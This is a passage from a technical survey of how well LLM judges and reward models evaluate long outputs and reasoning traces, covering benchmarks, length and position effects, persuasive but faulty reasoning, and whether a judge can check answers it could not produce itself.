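GPT-4o did fairly well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as responses got longer. It was least accurate when the error was in the middle of the response, a pattern called "lost in the middle". The other judge, a Skywork classifier reward model with 8 billion parameters, varied less in accuracy across lengths but was best at catching errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that this comes from its training pairs, which start with the same instruction and differ only later.

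The test included only these two models, so the contrast may not hold for generative judges and classifiers in general, although it fits the training-length experiment, where only the generative judges were sensitive to length. The test also suits a classifier unusually well. The two copies differ only in the inserted statement, so the classifier is right if the error lowers its score by any amount. Between two ordinary responses, differences in style and content could easily outweigh a small drop caused by an error.

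### Mistakes in real reasoning

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on mistakes that models had made on their own. Annotators with postgraduate degrees marked the errors in 1,236 reasoning traces (the working a model writes out). The traces averaged 4,418 tokens and 16 sections, and the judge had to list every section that contained an error.

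The score was F1, which combines recall $R$ (the share of faulty sections that the judge finds) with precision $P$ (the share of its flags that are right):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

GPT-4-turbo scored highest, at 41%. Among the small judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B both scored 25% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 19%. On average, Qwen2.5-7B found 22% of the faulty sections, and only 20% of the sections it flagged were actually faulty. These models are all old now, and current small models may well do better.

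The prompted judges did best on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and clearly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000. Greater difficulty may explain part of the drop. Scores also varied with the kind of mistake. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored 36% on calculation errors but 23% on strategy errors, which a judge can often recognise only by following the whole argument.

He and colleagues also tested process reward models, classifiers that score each section of the working in turn. Their performance changed less as traces got longer, but most performed poorly at every length. The best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reached 29%, higher than any prompted judge of up to 14 billion parameters in the study and the 72-billion-parameter version of the same model.

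When each step is easy to check, a small judge can find local faults reliably. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in the records of a simulated support desk. Four of the fault types left the final reply unchanged, so a 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs and flagged the matching clean runs just as often. When instructed to check each step, the same judge flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 clean runs.

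### Whole documents

A judge's ability to find planted faults is weak evidence of whether it can assess a whole document. Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench to test whole-document assessment. It contains 1,944 instances from six datasets, with outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens and labels from human annotators, most of them experts. The team tested eight judges unaided, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both. Creative writing had no suitable references, so the judges assessed it only unaided and with a rubric.

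Accuracy averaged 56% over the 32 combinations. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67%, and OpenAI's low-cost GPT-4o-mini scored 39% unaided. The table gives accuracy by task, averaged over the eight judges. The scientific surveys appear twice because experts ranked their structure and content separately.

| Task | Median tokens per output | Unaided | With rubric | With reference |
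|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 9,605 | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| Research reports, formatted documents | 9,610 | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 35,949 | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 35,949 | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Creative writing | 2,179 | 58% | 58% | – |
| Checking a final answer | 1,693 | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| Medical systematic reviews | 4,516 | 52% | 48% | 50% |

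The benchmark's outputs average 9,250 tokens, but their lengths vary widely. Half of the outputs in the answer-checking task are under 1,700 tokens, so its results are weaker evidence about very long texts than the average suggests.

Some of the low scores also reflect how hard the comparisons are for people. On the plain-text research reports, the original annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time, so judges that reach 71% with a rubric may have little room to improve. (The figures are not strictly comparable, because the judges' verdicts are checked against the average of several experts, which is steadier than any one expert's opinion.)

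The creative-writing pairs are hard by design, because their creators removed responses with factual or grammatical errors and matched each pair for length, leaving only differences of taste. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) told annotators of long-form writing to focus on correct content and proper use of source material, and found much higher agreement. Four large models agreed with the majority of five annotators on 70% to 82% of 300 pairs.

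### Why 50% is not always chance

Chen and colleagues compare their results with the 50% expected from random choice, but this baseline is too high where the judge scores outputs one at a time, because a tie earns credit only if the humans also tied. Suppose humans tie on a share $h$ of pairs and the judge ties on a share $t$. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the human ones, its expected accuracy is

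$$ht + \frac{(1-h)(1-t)}{2}.$$

With $h$ at 5% and $t$ at 30%, this is 35%. A judge with 42% accuracy would then be doing better than chance.

On the formatted research reports, GPT-4o-mini working unaided had the lowest accuracy of the eight judges (35%) but the highest rank correlation with the human scores (0.35). It ranked the reports slightly better than the stronger models did, and probably lost accuracy by giving many of them the same score.

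Huang and colleagues found a similar effect on Long-form RewardBench, where a tie between the chosen response and a rejected one also counts as an error. GPT-4o was right 61% of the time when it picked the best response directly, but 41% when it scored each response separately. A coarse scale can make a judge look worse than it is on long outputs of similar quality, but the ties are still a problem if the user needs the judge to tell those outputs apart.

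### Accuracy does not always fall with length

To isolate the effect of length, Chen and colleagues sorted each dataset by output length, split it into four equal groups, and measured the accuracy of four strong judges on each group. The judges had no rubric or reference. Accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer on three datasets: the formatted research reports, the scientific surveys and the answer-checking task.

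On the plain-text reports, all four judges did better on the second-shortest group than on the shortest or longest. Accuracy on creative writing did not fall with length, and some judges did better on the longer pieces. The medical reviews showed no clear trend. Accuracy therefore does not always fall as outputs get longer, at least for strong judges.

Where accuracy fell as outputs got longer, the cause may have been harder comparisons rather than length. Each survey topic has four surveys: one written by people, averaging about 23,000 tokens; two from elaborate automated systems, averaging 42,000 and 47,000; and one from a simple baseline system, averaging 2,000. A pair's length is the average of its two outputs, so most of the shorter pairs include the baseline's survey, which presumably makes them easy to judge. The longest pairs compare the two elaborate systems' surveys and may be much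 harder to judge. Accuracy could therefore fall from the first group to the last even if length made no difference. Difficulty could also explain some of the fall on the answer-checking task.

Judges' accuracy declines more clearly on very long records of AI agents, which work through a task by calling software tools. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges were fairly stable on records under 4,000 tokens, but accuracy dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for judges that compared two records in one prompt, probably because they had twice as much to read. When the researchers sorted records by number of turns instead of tokens, very short records were also hard, and those of medium length were the easiest.

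The agent records also contain an example of information that a judge has to connect across a long text. When a user changed the request partway through, weak judges often favoured agents that had completed the original plan. Each step could look competent by itself, and the judge had to remember the changed request to see that the steps no longer helped.

### Mistaking coverage for an answer

Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the judge failed to weigh coverage against relevance. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, for a catalyst whose molecules might be oriented in various directions. The difficulty was choosing the direction of the field. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences addressed that difficulty, and the rest covered the program's commands and other general topics. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26,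 while the human score was 5.87.

In another case, the user asked about the implementation of Streamable HTTP, a technique Anthropic had recently released. The response was about 14,000 tokens long and mainly covered a different Anthropic streaming feature. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the response 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

Two selected cases cannot show how often this happens, but they show why length can inflate a score even when the judge has no simple preference for long text. A long response on the wrong topic still contains many accurate details that the judge can reward, and a judge that lacks knowledge of the subject may fail to identify them as irrelevant.

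### What references and rubrics change

A reference answer helped most where the task had a definite answer. On the answer-checking task, it raised mean accuracy from 55% to 82%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy doubled from 40% to 80%, close to that of the much stronger GPT-5.2, which rose from 71% to 82%. With a reference, the judge only has to check whether two answers match, which is exactly what the labels in this dataset record. The gain would therefore probably be smaller if the references contained mistakes.

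References were less useful for open-ended documents. They hardly changed mean accuracy on the formatted reports, and on survey content they lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 28% to 17%. GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation with the experts fell to −0.57, so it tended to rank the surveys in the opposite order.

Rubrics had mixed effects too. They raised accuracy by 16 points on the plain-text reports, perhaps because the experts had scored those reports on similar criteria, such as comprehensiveness and readability. But they lowered accuracy by 9 points on survey content and by 4 on the medical reviews. Overall, the judge was slightly less accurate with both a rubric and a reference (58%) than with the reference alone (59%).

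Having the judge reason more did not reliably help either. When Chen and colleagues turned on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, which makes it reason at length before giving a verdict, its accuracy rose on the formatted reports and creative writing but fell overall, from 58% to 53%.

### Order changes and overfull prompts

Some judges of long outputs respond more to the order of the candidates than to their content. Chen and colleagues gave unaided judges each creative-writing pair in both orders and counted how often a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times. GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62%, Qwen3-32B without thinking on 16%, and Kimi-K2.6, a large model, on 11%.

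If a judge changes its choice when the two responses are swapped, it is right in exactly one of the two orders. Such pairs account for about 39 points of GPT-4o-mini's 51% average accuracy on creative writing, so it judged at most 12% of pairs correctly in both orders. For Qwen3-32B without thinking, the same calculation gives at most 54%. Only Qwen3-32B would be of any use for choosing between individual pieces of writing, even though the two judges' average accuracies are fairly similar, at 51% and 62%.

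These rates do not show that length causes the inconsistency. The pieces are long, with a median of about 2,200 tokens, but the differences between them are also matters of taste, and there is no matching set of short pieces to compare them with. Position bias affects verdicts on ordinary short outputs too.

Some prompts are too long for the judge to return a verdict. In the survey task, the judge ranks all four surveys at once, so the prompt contains about 115,000 tokens even without a reference or rubric, and many models accept no more than 128,000. Chen and colleagues count overflows as errors, along with refusals triggered by a judge's safety rules, which happened on some reports about criminal law. Both wrong verdicts and missing ones therefore lower the reported accuracy.

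The alternative is to cut the prompt to fit the judge's context window. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), judges were less accurate on prompts that had to be truncated in this way, and the drop was often large for models with short windows. But most of these models were less accurate than the best judge even on prompts that fitted, so a larger window alone would not have closed the gap.

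### How few small judges have faced long outputs

LongJudgeBench includes no open model smaller than 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-4o-mini. Lei and colleagues compared only large models' judgments with people's. The main test here of ordinary small generative judges against human labels on long outputs uses reasoning traces from He and colleagues, which average less than half the length of LongJudgeBench's outputs.

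Long-form RewardBench covers more small models, most of them classifiers. A Skywork classifier with 3 billion parameters came first overall with 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 with 74.6%. The mathematics subset is better evidence because it is the only one that other language models did not label. Responses there average about 6,000 tokens, and the judge has to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. The 3-billion-parameter classifier was right 79% of the time, and the leading classifiers of 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 68% to 73%. GPT-4o scored 73%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90%. Huang and colleagues attribute the classifiers' limit to their inability to write out reasoning.

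The benchmark from Tang and colleagues has even longer inputs, although source documents make up most of that length. The table shows how accuracy in choosing between two answers varies with input length. The last row shows the version of Selene-Mini that they trained on long examples.

| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65% | 27% | 19% | 1% |
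| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 60% | 61% | 59% | 43% |
| Selene-Mini (8B) | 58% | 51% | 59% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 60% | 70% | 81% |
| Selene-Mini, trained on long inputs | 64% | 63% | 63% | 82% |

Con-J-Qwen2-7B's score of 1% is far below chance, so it presumably failed to return usable verdicts beyond its 32,000-token limit. Tang and colleagues found some replies that were badly formatted and others in which the explanation contradicted the verdict.

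Accuracy in the two strongest rows rises at 128,000 tokens, so the longest items were evidently not the hardest to judge. This makes the declines in the upper rows more informative, because those judges lost accuracy on items where others gained it. Selene-Mini shows that an 8-billion-parameter judge need not decline this way. Decision-only judges also vary. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Kev-4B's accuracy was down to 44% at 64,000 tokens, though on only nine items.

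A small judge can also avoid reading the whole output. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) compared three ways for a model to rate a book: scoring each chapter and averaging the scores, revising one running evaluation after every chapter, and judging a summary of the plot and characters together with excerpts of the writing. They tested these on 600 novels averaging 121,000 tokens, with average Goodreads ratings as labels. Chapter averages and summaries worked better than the running evaluation. Chapter averages were better for assessing detail, and summaries were more efficient.

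They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 176,000 reader reviews to judge books from summaries. On 150 other books, its scores matched the order of readers' ratings better than GPT-4o's did. The comparison slightly favors the small model, which had learned from reviews on the same site. The small model also relied on GPT-4o to read every book and write the summaries, so using it reduced only the cost of judging. Such summaries may be enough for rating novels, but a summary of a proof would probably leave out the single wrong step that makes the proof incorrect.

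## How a visible chain of reasoning sways the verdict

Besides making an output longer, a reasoning trace gives the judge reasons to believe the answer, and those reasons can be false. Researchers measure this effect by showing the judge the same question and answer with and without the trace.

Suppose a question asks for the average speed of a cyclist who rides 30 kilometres out at 15 km/h and the same 30 kilometres back at 30 km/h. Response A is only "20 km/h". Response B reads: "The two legs are equally long, so they count equally towards the average. Adding 15 and 30 and halving the sum gives 22.5. This is midway between the two speeds, as it should be. The average speed is 22.5 km/h."

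Response A is right, because 60 kilometres in three hours is 20 km/h. The only false step in response B is in its first sentence, since the cyclist spends twice as long on the slow leg. The arithmetic is correct and the closing check fits the result, so a judge that only checks whether each line follows from the one before will probably miss the error. Finding the error isn't enough to reject the answer, because faulty working sometimes ends in the right number. The judge also has to redo the step, get 20, and not mark response A down for showing no working.

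### The same answer with and without its reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested ten judges on up to 500 questions from each of two factual sets (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and two mathematics sets (GSM8K and MATH-500). The judge saw the final answer either alone or with the generator's reasoning, and never saw a reference answer. It had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without explaining. A rejection in this study may therefore mean only that the judge was unsure, not that it considered the answer wrong.

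The table covers Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, 23% of which were correct. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, while the figures here are shares of the wrong answers and of the correct ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Correct answers rejected: answer only | Correct answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
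| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 81% | 16% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

All three small judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, 34% of all answers were wrong ones that it rejected at first but accepted after seeing the reasoning. In one example, the question is when Toyota first came to the United States. The reasoning mentions 1957, the reference answer, but dismisses it and gives 1958 as the commonly accepted date.

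Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges are more selective and can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence. The raw accuracies support this: when the reasoning was shown, accuracy rose from 63% to 76% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 76% to 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 77%, so becoming stricter was enough to gain accuracy. If half the answers had been right, the error rates in the table imply that accuracy would have risen slightly for DeepSeek-V3.1 (73% to 76%), fallen slightly for GPT-4o (79% to 77%) and fallen more for Claude (81% to 74%). Claude's results also deserve less weight. When it was not shown the reasoning, it accepted 91% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers but only 36% of Qwen3-14B's, a difference that is hard to explain by the answers themselves.

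GSM8K has the opposite imbalance, with 94% of the answers correct. Seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75% to 95%, but it then accepted 99% of all answers. On a balanced set of 70 correct and 70 incorrect MATH-500 answers, seeing the reasoning lowered accuracy from 68% to 58% for Qwen3-8B, from 80% to 56% for Qwen3-14B and from 96% to 90% for GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B instead improved from 53% to 64%, mostly because it stopped rejecting correct answers.

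The strong judges' advantage also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the Natural Questions set, GPT-4o accepted 17% of its wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. Claude accepted 12% and 63%. Qwen3-8B accepted 91% with the reasoning visible, only slightly more than GPT-4o. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible even when its answer is wrong. If so, a judge that is rarely misled by one model's reasoning may still be misled by that of a better model.

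### Fluency and factual accuracy

To find out what in the reasoning persuades a judge, Tu and colleagues added four sentences of general knowledge to each trace, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The sentences were true but irrelevant, so they interrupted the argument without adding an error, which let the researchers test the effect of fluency. They then made the sentences false one at a time, for example by changing 365 days to 100, to test the effect of factual accuracy.

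When the sentences were at the start of the trace, the share of answers each judge accepted changed as follows. This test used a different sample of Natural Questions, in which 45% of the answers were right.

| Judge | Original reasoning | Four true sentences added | One of the four made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 61% | 59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 58% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 93% | 95% |
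| GPT-4o | 49% | 18% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24% | 1% | 1% |

Breaking the flow of the reasoning had a far larger effect than introducing the first false statement. Making more of the sentences false had no consistent effect. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell to 48% by the last version, while GPT-4o's fell to 8% and then rose again to 23%. The additions made every trace longer, yet most judges accepted fewer answers, so length alone cannot explain why a trace persuades them.

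The experiment reveals less about factual accuracy than it seems to, though, because a false statement about the Earth's orbit does not affect an argument about Toyota, and a judge could reasonably ignore it. A better test would put the falsehood in a step that the answer depends on. The lower acceptance rates don't show better judgement either. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1% of the answers when 45% were right, so it must have rejected nearly all the correct ones.

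The position of the sentences also mattered. The four true sentences lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance to 61% when placed at the start of the trace, but only to 86% when placed at the end. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader who sees a problem early and distrusts everything after it.

### A bare correct answer against a worked wrong one

The cyclist example closely resembles a test in M-JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges of image-and-text tasks. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) paired a correct answer of the form "Final Answer: X" with a strong model's well-structured but wrong chain of reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the correct answer 2.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 4.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large models, 23%.

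The researchers used questions for which every model they sampled had failed to produce a correct chain, so the judges would often have been unable to answer them either. But a judge that guessed with no preference for worked answers would be right half the time, far more often than 2.7%. The preference has some justification, since worked answers may well be right more often than bare ones in ordinary use. It is still a serious problem if the generators being compared differ in how much working they show.

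When both responses contained reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B did not favour the longer chain. It was right 65% of the time when the shorter chain was correct and 52% when the longer one was. GPT-4.1 did favour the longer chain, scoring 34% and 79% in the same two cases. For the small judge, the presence of reasoning seems to matter much more than its length. These results come from questions with images, which a judge may also misread, so the size of the effect could differ for text. *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that fabricated reasoning in text tests misled both ordinary models and models trained to reason.

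Chen, Yao and colleagues also tested whether different training data would help. They generated 13,000 pairs that each contained one short and one long chain of reasoning, either of which could be the correct response. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on 142,000 ordinary preference pairs raised its accuracy on all the test pairs of unequal length only from 25% to 26%. Adding the 13,000 new pairs raised it to 34%, and a version that used them in reinforcement learning (training by rewarding correct verdicts) reached 45%. This is some evidence that the mix of training examples matters, in particular whether it includes pairs in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one. Long examples alone would not necessarily teach a judge to prefer the short answer in such pairs. However, the test pairs resemble the new training pairs, and even the best version remained below 50%.

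### Finding the false step

A judge could resist a persuasive wrong answer if it reliably found the error in the reasoning. None of the judges that He and colleagues tested reliably found such errors, and using a larger model helped only a little. Qwen2.5 reached an F1 of 27% with 32 billion parameters, two percentage points more than with 14 billion.

Training on long reasoning did not help in that study. Two Qwen models further trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored 13% (14 billion parameters) and 16% (32 billion), well below the ordinary versions of the same size. If short training answers were the main obstacle, these models should have scored higher than the ordinary versions. The result counts against the simplest version of the training-mismatch hypothesis, but it isn't conclusive, because the models may have lost some of their ability to follow the grading instructions.

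Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, set a harder test with newer judges. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to olympiad problems, most of them proofs, and mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. The judges had to decide whether each solution was entirely correct and, in a separate run, name the first wrong step. If a judge handles a share $a$ of the correct solutions rightly and a share $b$ of the flawed ones, its score is

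$$\frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

so a judge that passes everything gets zero.

| Judge | Parameters | Is the solution correct? | Which step is wrong first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 44% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 7 billion | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 72% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 63% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 70% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 billion | 83% | 45% |
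| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 63% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 28% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 84% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | not published | 90% | 70% |

Model size is a poor guide to judging ability here. Qwen3-8B beat Llama-3.3-70B by a wide margin, probably in part because the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Every judge in the table was better at recognizing that a solution was flawed than at locating the error.

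For Qwen3-8B, the published scores on the second task imply that $a$ and $b$ were 69% and 23%. Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges pass almost everything, so the lower figure is presumably $b$, the share of flawed solutions in which it named the right step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim and proved it for a single input. A 36-billion-parameter judge accepted the step, while the annotators rejected it. (The annotators had the official solutions to hand, and the judges did not.)

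By late 2026 the largest models were much better at this. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra mark errors in reasoning traces without a reference answer, and a second OpenAI model confirmed 42 of the 48 marked positions it audited. The audit relied on the second model's judgment rather than people's, and it did not measure how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed.

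Logical errors remain difficult to detect. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningLens*, had GPT-5.4 insert errors into clean traces, checked the results by hand and kept 130. Their system reads a trace in pieces, keeps a compressed memory of what came before and can call tools. Running on Qwen3-32B, it had an overall F1 of 66% but found only 26% of the logical errors. On the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its overall F1 was 82% and it found 48% of the logical errors. The overall scores are higher partly because they include needless repetition and unsafe content, which are easier to spot.

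An error can also be hard to locate because it shows only later, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out. Suppose response B went on to calculate the length of the ride. At 22.5 km/h, 60 kilometres take 2 hours 40 minutes, but the two legs take 3 hours in total. A judge reading line by line might object to this calculation, although the error is in the first sentence. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), four large models looked for defects in answers to competition mathematics, and long reasoning from an uncorrected false premise was among the most damaging kinds. The jury's findings were not compared with human labels.

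Mathematical reasoning is also simpler to judge than legal or medical reasoning, which can be logically valid but rest on a fact that is nowhere in the case file. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 100,000 annotated instances from medicine, law and academic review. The labels mark violations of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, bias and fairness, groundedness (whether the source material supports a statement), helpfulness and harmlessness. State-of-the-art judges had trouble with subtle reasoning errors in these long contexts.

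Zhao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to build Judge-R1, a judge that searches over several turns before it decides. It consistently beat single-turn judges across the three fields and six principles. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training, because Judge-R1 could also look things up. For groundedness in particular, the ability to search may matter more than a better ability to follow an argument.

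### Choosing what the judge sees

An evaluator can show the judge the final answer, the full reasoning trace or a summary. When a question has one right answer and the evaluator has a trustworthy reference for it, the final answer is usually enough, and the trace only adds computation and a chance of misleading the judge. However, a judge that sees only the final answer will pass a right answer reached by bad reasoning. This option is rarely available for proofs, because the reasoning is the answer.

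Without a reference, the choice is harder. The results from Tu and colleagues on Natural Questions show how it affects a comparison between generators:

| Generator | Answers actually correct | Accepted by Qwen3-8B: answer only | Accepted by Qwen3-8B: with reasoning | Accepted by GPT-4o: answer only | Accepted by GPT-4o: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 58% | 88% | 44% | 41% |
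| Qwen3-14B | 31% | 60% | 91% | 45% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 64% | 94% | 52% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | 47% | 94% | 53% | 92% |

The small judge ranked the best generator last when it saw only the answers. When it also saw the reasoning, its ranking was roughly right, but its scores showed a gap of 6 points where the real gap was 23, and the ranking may reflect how persuasive each generator is. GPT-4o ranked the generators correctly with and without the reasoning, but with it, its estimate of DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy was twice the real figure.

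Showing the full trace makes sense when the evaluator cares about the reasoning itself, but the evaluator then has to define clearly what the verdict measures. In *CALM* (2026), a large judge rates shortened traces for completeness, coherence, conciseness and whether the working supports the stated answer. The prompt instructs the judge not to solve the problem. This is a reasonable way to assess a derivation, but response B in the cyclist example could score well on most of these criteria.

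A model's final answer can also contradict its reasoning trace. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put Qwen3-32B under repeated pressure to change its answers. On one question set, in about half of the cases where the model first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning still ended at the correct one. A judge that relies more on the reasoning than on the final answer could mark such a response correct.

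A summary takes less compute to read than the full trace and can safely omit much of it, since He and colleagues found that 27% of the sections in their traces were redundant. But the model writing the summary may drop the false step or silently repair the argument. It might summarize response B only as averaging the speeds of two equal legs, which sounds fine. Tu and colleagues tested only the two extremes, so it is unclear whether a summary would persuade a small judge less than the full trace does.

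Showing the judge extracts from the reasoning avoids rewriting it, but requires a way to pick the right sections. In tests by He and colleagues, the section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest was faulty 49% of the time. Choosing the five lowest-scoring sections raised its hit rate to 83%, though much weaker models reached 65% or more with five choices. A judge that saw only those sections would have less text to sway it, but it could miss an error that depends on a much earlier part of the reasoning.

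## Whether a small judge can check an answer it could not produce

A small judge may accept a flawed solution because it cannot solve the problem itself, and so has no sure way of telling a right answer from a plausible wrong one, whatever the length of the answers it was trained on. This is the main alternative to the training-mismatch hypothesis. The two explanations are hard to separate because long outputs usually answer hard questions.

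### When checking is easier than solving

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, so a judge that could not find the factors can still confirm them.

Other answers contain much less that helps the judge check them. If a generator claims that 8,051 is prime, the judge can refute this only by finding a factor, which is the original problem. If the answer to a word problem is just a number, the judge has to do the calculation to know whether it is right. Questions of fact can be harder still, because the judge can't use reasoning to produce a date it doesn't know. Checking is most clearly easier than answering when the output includes working that the judge can follow line by line.

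A model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. These routes can be very hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed one by following it. After training on examples, the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones with at least 98% accuracy on new cases, although it had not learned to generate valid cycles.

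The paper also proves a general version for implicit reward models, which score a response $y$ to a question $x$ by how much training has raised its probability:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Suppose training doubles the probability of each correct answer from one in a billion to two in a billion, and hardly changes the probability of the wrong ones. Correct answers then score about $\beta \log 2$ and wrong ones about zero, so the model separates them perfectly, although it would almost never write a correct answer itself. Checking without solving is therefore possible after suitable training, but an off-the-shelf judge has had no such training.

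The evidence is weaker for ordinary reasoning. Pandit and colleagues also had their three generators check their own olympiad solutions. Each model labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right as a solver, which the researchers take as a hopeful sign that judges can be weaker than generators. But if 70% of the steps are right, a judge that calls every step correct will also be right 70% of the time. The result therefore shows only that the models checked better than such a judge would.

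*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured solving and judging separately. It tested 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o, each as both generator and judge, on 4,444 questions about mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model attempted each question 64 times, which gave a good estimate of how often the model could solve it. The judges saw no reference answer.

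Better solvers were generally better judges, but how much solving ability mattered depended on the difficulty of the problem. On easy problems, it made little difference. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability, and on hard ones it improved only once solving ability passed a threshold. In some cases, GPT-4o was no more useful than Qwen2.5-7B for filtering out wrong answers, because neither helped much.

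Harder problems mainly made judges less likely to accept correct answers. One likely reason is that a judge works out its own answer, gets it wrong, and rejects a correct answer that differs from it. Judges' ability to catch wrong answers depended more on the model that generated them, since strong models' errors were harder to detect.

### Questions the judge can answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges are reliable only on questions they can answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected their reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts labelled the 1,200 responses.

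Five of these six models then served as judges. Gemma 2 2B was left out because it broke the required format too often. Because each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could sort its verdicts by whether it had answered correctly. The table gives kappa with the experts for pairs with one correct and one incorrect response.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: expert reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: own answer as reference | Answered wrongly: expert reference |
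|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, Phi-4 judged no better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly itself. The larger judges also did much worse on questions they had answered wrongly, so the problem is not limited to small models. Giving the judges an expert reference restored most of the lost performance. Using a judge's own wrong answer as the reference did not help, and it made GPT-4o less reliable.

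Questions that a judge cannot answer are probably harder to grade for other reasons too, so the drop between the two groups of questions may not be due to ability alone. The effect of the reference answer is better evidence about ability, because the judge, the questions and the responses stay the same.

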